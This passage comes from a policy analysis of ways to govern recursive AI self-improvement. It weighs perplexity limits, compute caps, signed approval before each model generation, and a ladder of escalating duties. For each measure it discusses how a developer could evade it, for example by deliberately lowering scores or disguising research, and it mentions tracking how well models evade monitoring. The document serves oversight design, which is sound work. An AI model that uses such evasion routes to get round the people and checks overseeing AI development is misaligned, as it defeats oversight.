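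Another problem is progress that a company discovers but is not allowed to use. After a one-year freeze, the company might make a normal year's progress at once, which in Anthropic's example is equivalent to having nine times the computing power. A thief could also take the unused algorithms to a country outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit if a reasonable third party judges it, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare. But they think existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A perplexity limit would not stop that researcher from starting RSI.

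A developer determined to cheat would deliberately lower its score, concentrate on reinforcement learning and save its best algorithms for later, while an honest one would have to hold back its pretraining and let others see how good its models were. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures helps OpenAI's competitors. The limit would also have to cover unreleased models, since Anthropic's data include three internal models, and the one from November is well ahead of any model the company sells.

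Kaplan also suggests tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover most of what perplexity misses. But after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could measure the speed-up only roughly.

### A signature before each new model

Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Governments could regulate that oversight directly by requiring a named person to approve each new generation of models before training starts, or by limiting how much computing power a company may use for research without human review.

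An AI company's executive could personally certify which parts of a new model AI had designed, what the safety tests had found and who had checked the results. The signature would be easy to check, because inspectors could ask for one for every large run in the chip records, and it would give the executive a reason to be careful. Chief executives of companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to certify their accounts personally since 2002, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

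The rule would have to define a new generation carefully, because a company could otherwise keep training one model for years and call every improvement an update. Drafters could require a new signature whenever a model's total training, including reinforcement learning, had grown by 50% since the last signature.

A compulsory wait before each signature would also slow the loop. With 60-day waits that could not overlap, a company could start at most six generations a year, however fast its AI researchers worked. But the rule would not limit how much each generation could improve on the last. Six generations would multiply quality by about 11 in a year if each were 1.5 times as good as the one before, and by 729 if each were three times as good.

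A ceiling on unreviewed computing power would apply between the signatures, but a percentage that sounds reasonable can be far too high. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025, so a 20% ceiling would allow 174,000 to go unreviewed. On the higher of the earlier estimates, 10,000 AI researchers and their experiments would need about 157,000, so the entire closed loop could run legally. Setting the limit as a number of chips instead of a percentage would also stop the allowance from growing with the company.

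Proper review need not take many people, because experiments vary greatly in size. If the 20 largest of a day's 500 experiments use 95% of the computing power, one person could spend 20 minutes reviewing each and finish in under seven hours. The other 480 would run without review, but they would use only 5% of the computing power.

A developer determined to cheat would break up large experiments, disguise research as work for customers, or hire someone to sign whatever the AI produced. Planted faults would expose a signer who didn't check the work. An honest developer would lose several weeks per model generation and some of its researchers' time, far less than it would lose under MIRI's cap. It could still build any model its reviewers understood.

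### A ladder of small duties

A ladder has several early-warning thresholds below the red line, and crossing each one automatically gives a company a modest duty. Huxiu's five levels are similar, but they don't come with immediate duties. MIRI's treaty also has a staged version, which begins with transparency, but its stages follow political will rather than progress in AI.

The table shows what a ladder based on the pace of progress might look like. The last column applies the earlier bell-curve calculation to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

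| Pace compared with a fixed earlier period | Automatic duty | Chance that Anthropic had passed it by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Monthly reports to governments on research computing power and AI's share of the work | 93–98% |
| 2 times | Resident inspectors with access to job records | 37–56% |
| 3 times | A signature and a 60-day wait before each large training run | Under 1% |
| 5 times, or reviewers who miss most planted faults | A pause until a panel rules | Practically zero |

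These percentages include only the statistical error in one index, so the real uncertainty is larger. But a mistake would matter much less than it would under a single red line. If a panel wrongly decided that Anthropic had doubled its pace, Anthropic would only have to accept some inspectors.

Companies also have less reason to cheat on small duties. If a company has a 20% chance of being caught falsifying its figures and would then pay $100 million, its expected penalty is $20 million. It would rather file reports that cost $1 million than take that risk, but it might well cheat to avoid a pause that would cost $500 million. The upper steps of the ladder therefore need stronger inspection and heavier penalties than the lower ones. The ladder provides some of that inspection, because inspectors arrive before the expensive duties begin.

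For the lowest step, the increase in researchers' labour may be a better measure than the pace of progress, because a threshold based on labour would give earlier warning. Cotra calculates that to double overall progress, AI must multiply researchers' labour by about four to nine, since progress also depends on computing power. The multiple needed may now be about ten, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about 12. If labour and computing power are given equal weight, working backwards suggests that AI that doubled researchers' labour would raise the overall pace to only about 1.2 times. Surveys are a weak way to measure the increase in labour, but they may be good enough to trigger a report.

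The steps could also come too close together. In the growth model's slower example of acceleration, going from twice to three times the original pace takes almost eight months. With Chan and colleagues' figures, it takes just over three months. METR's ruling on the July models took 113 days, so a company could reach the next step while a panel was still deciding about the last one. Automatic duties would help only if a provisional measurement were enough to trigger them.

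Usable tests may also run out before AI systems reach the last threshold. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to test, so a threshold tied to a particular benchmark might be useless a year later. And if a company passes three thresholds and nothing terrible happens, its government will be tempted to raise the fourth.

A developer determined to cheat would keep its measured figures just below the next step, or secretly reach the top step while its declared figures were still at the bottom. An honest developer would face few burdens at first, mainly some loss of confidentiality and extra paperwork, and would know beforehand what burdens each advance would bring.

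### Comparing the lines

| Line | Definition | Observable signs | Warning time | Accepted judge | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSI itself | Disputed | Poor without transcripts and interviews | Uncertain, perhaps months | None | Proposals range from talks to sabotage |
| Compute cap | Clear for training, vague for research | Good at large sites, poor at small or hidden ones | Potentially years, but less as algorithms improve | A US–China council, in MIRI's draft | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption |
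| Perplexity limit | Clear once companies share a test and a method | Good only for auditors inside the company | Uncertain, because later training can add so much | None named | None named |
| Signature and review | Clear for signatures, vague for proper review | Good with chip records, better with planted faults | At least one waiting period per generation | None yet, though a national regulator could start | An order to stop the run |
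| Ladder | Depends on the measure at each step | Better after inspectors arrive | Good unless the steps come too close together | None yet, but small duties make one easier to accept | Fixed beforehand for each step |

A compute cap or a perplexity limit stops the leader first and lets everyone else catch up, so the United States has more to lose from either than China does. Signatures and reviews place about the same burden on every company for each new model, which should make them easier to negotiate.

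Governments could use several proxies together, because a trick that defeats one is often detectable by another. A company that deliberately worsens its model's perplexity score will still do well on tests of the finished model, and one that moves its effort to reinforcement learning will still need chips for it. However, if any single failed check triggers a response, every extra proxy adds false alarms. Governments could therefore send inspectors after one failed check but require two for a pause.
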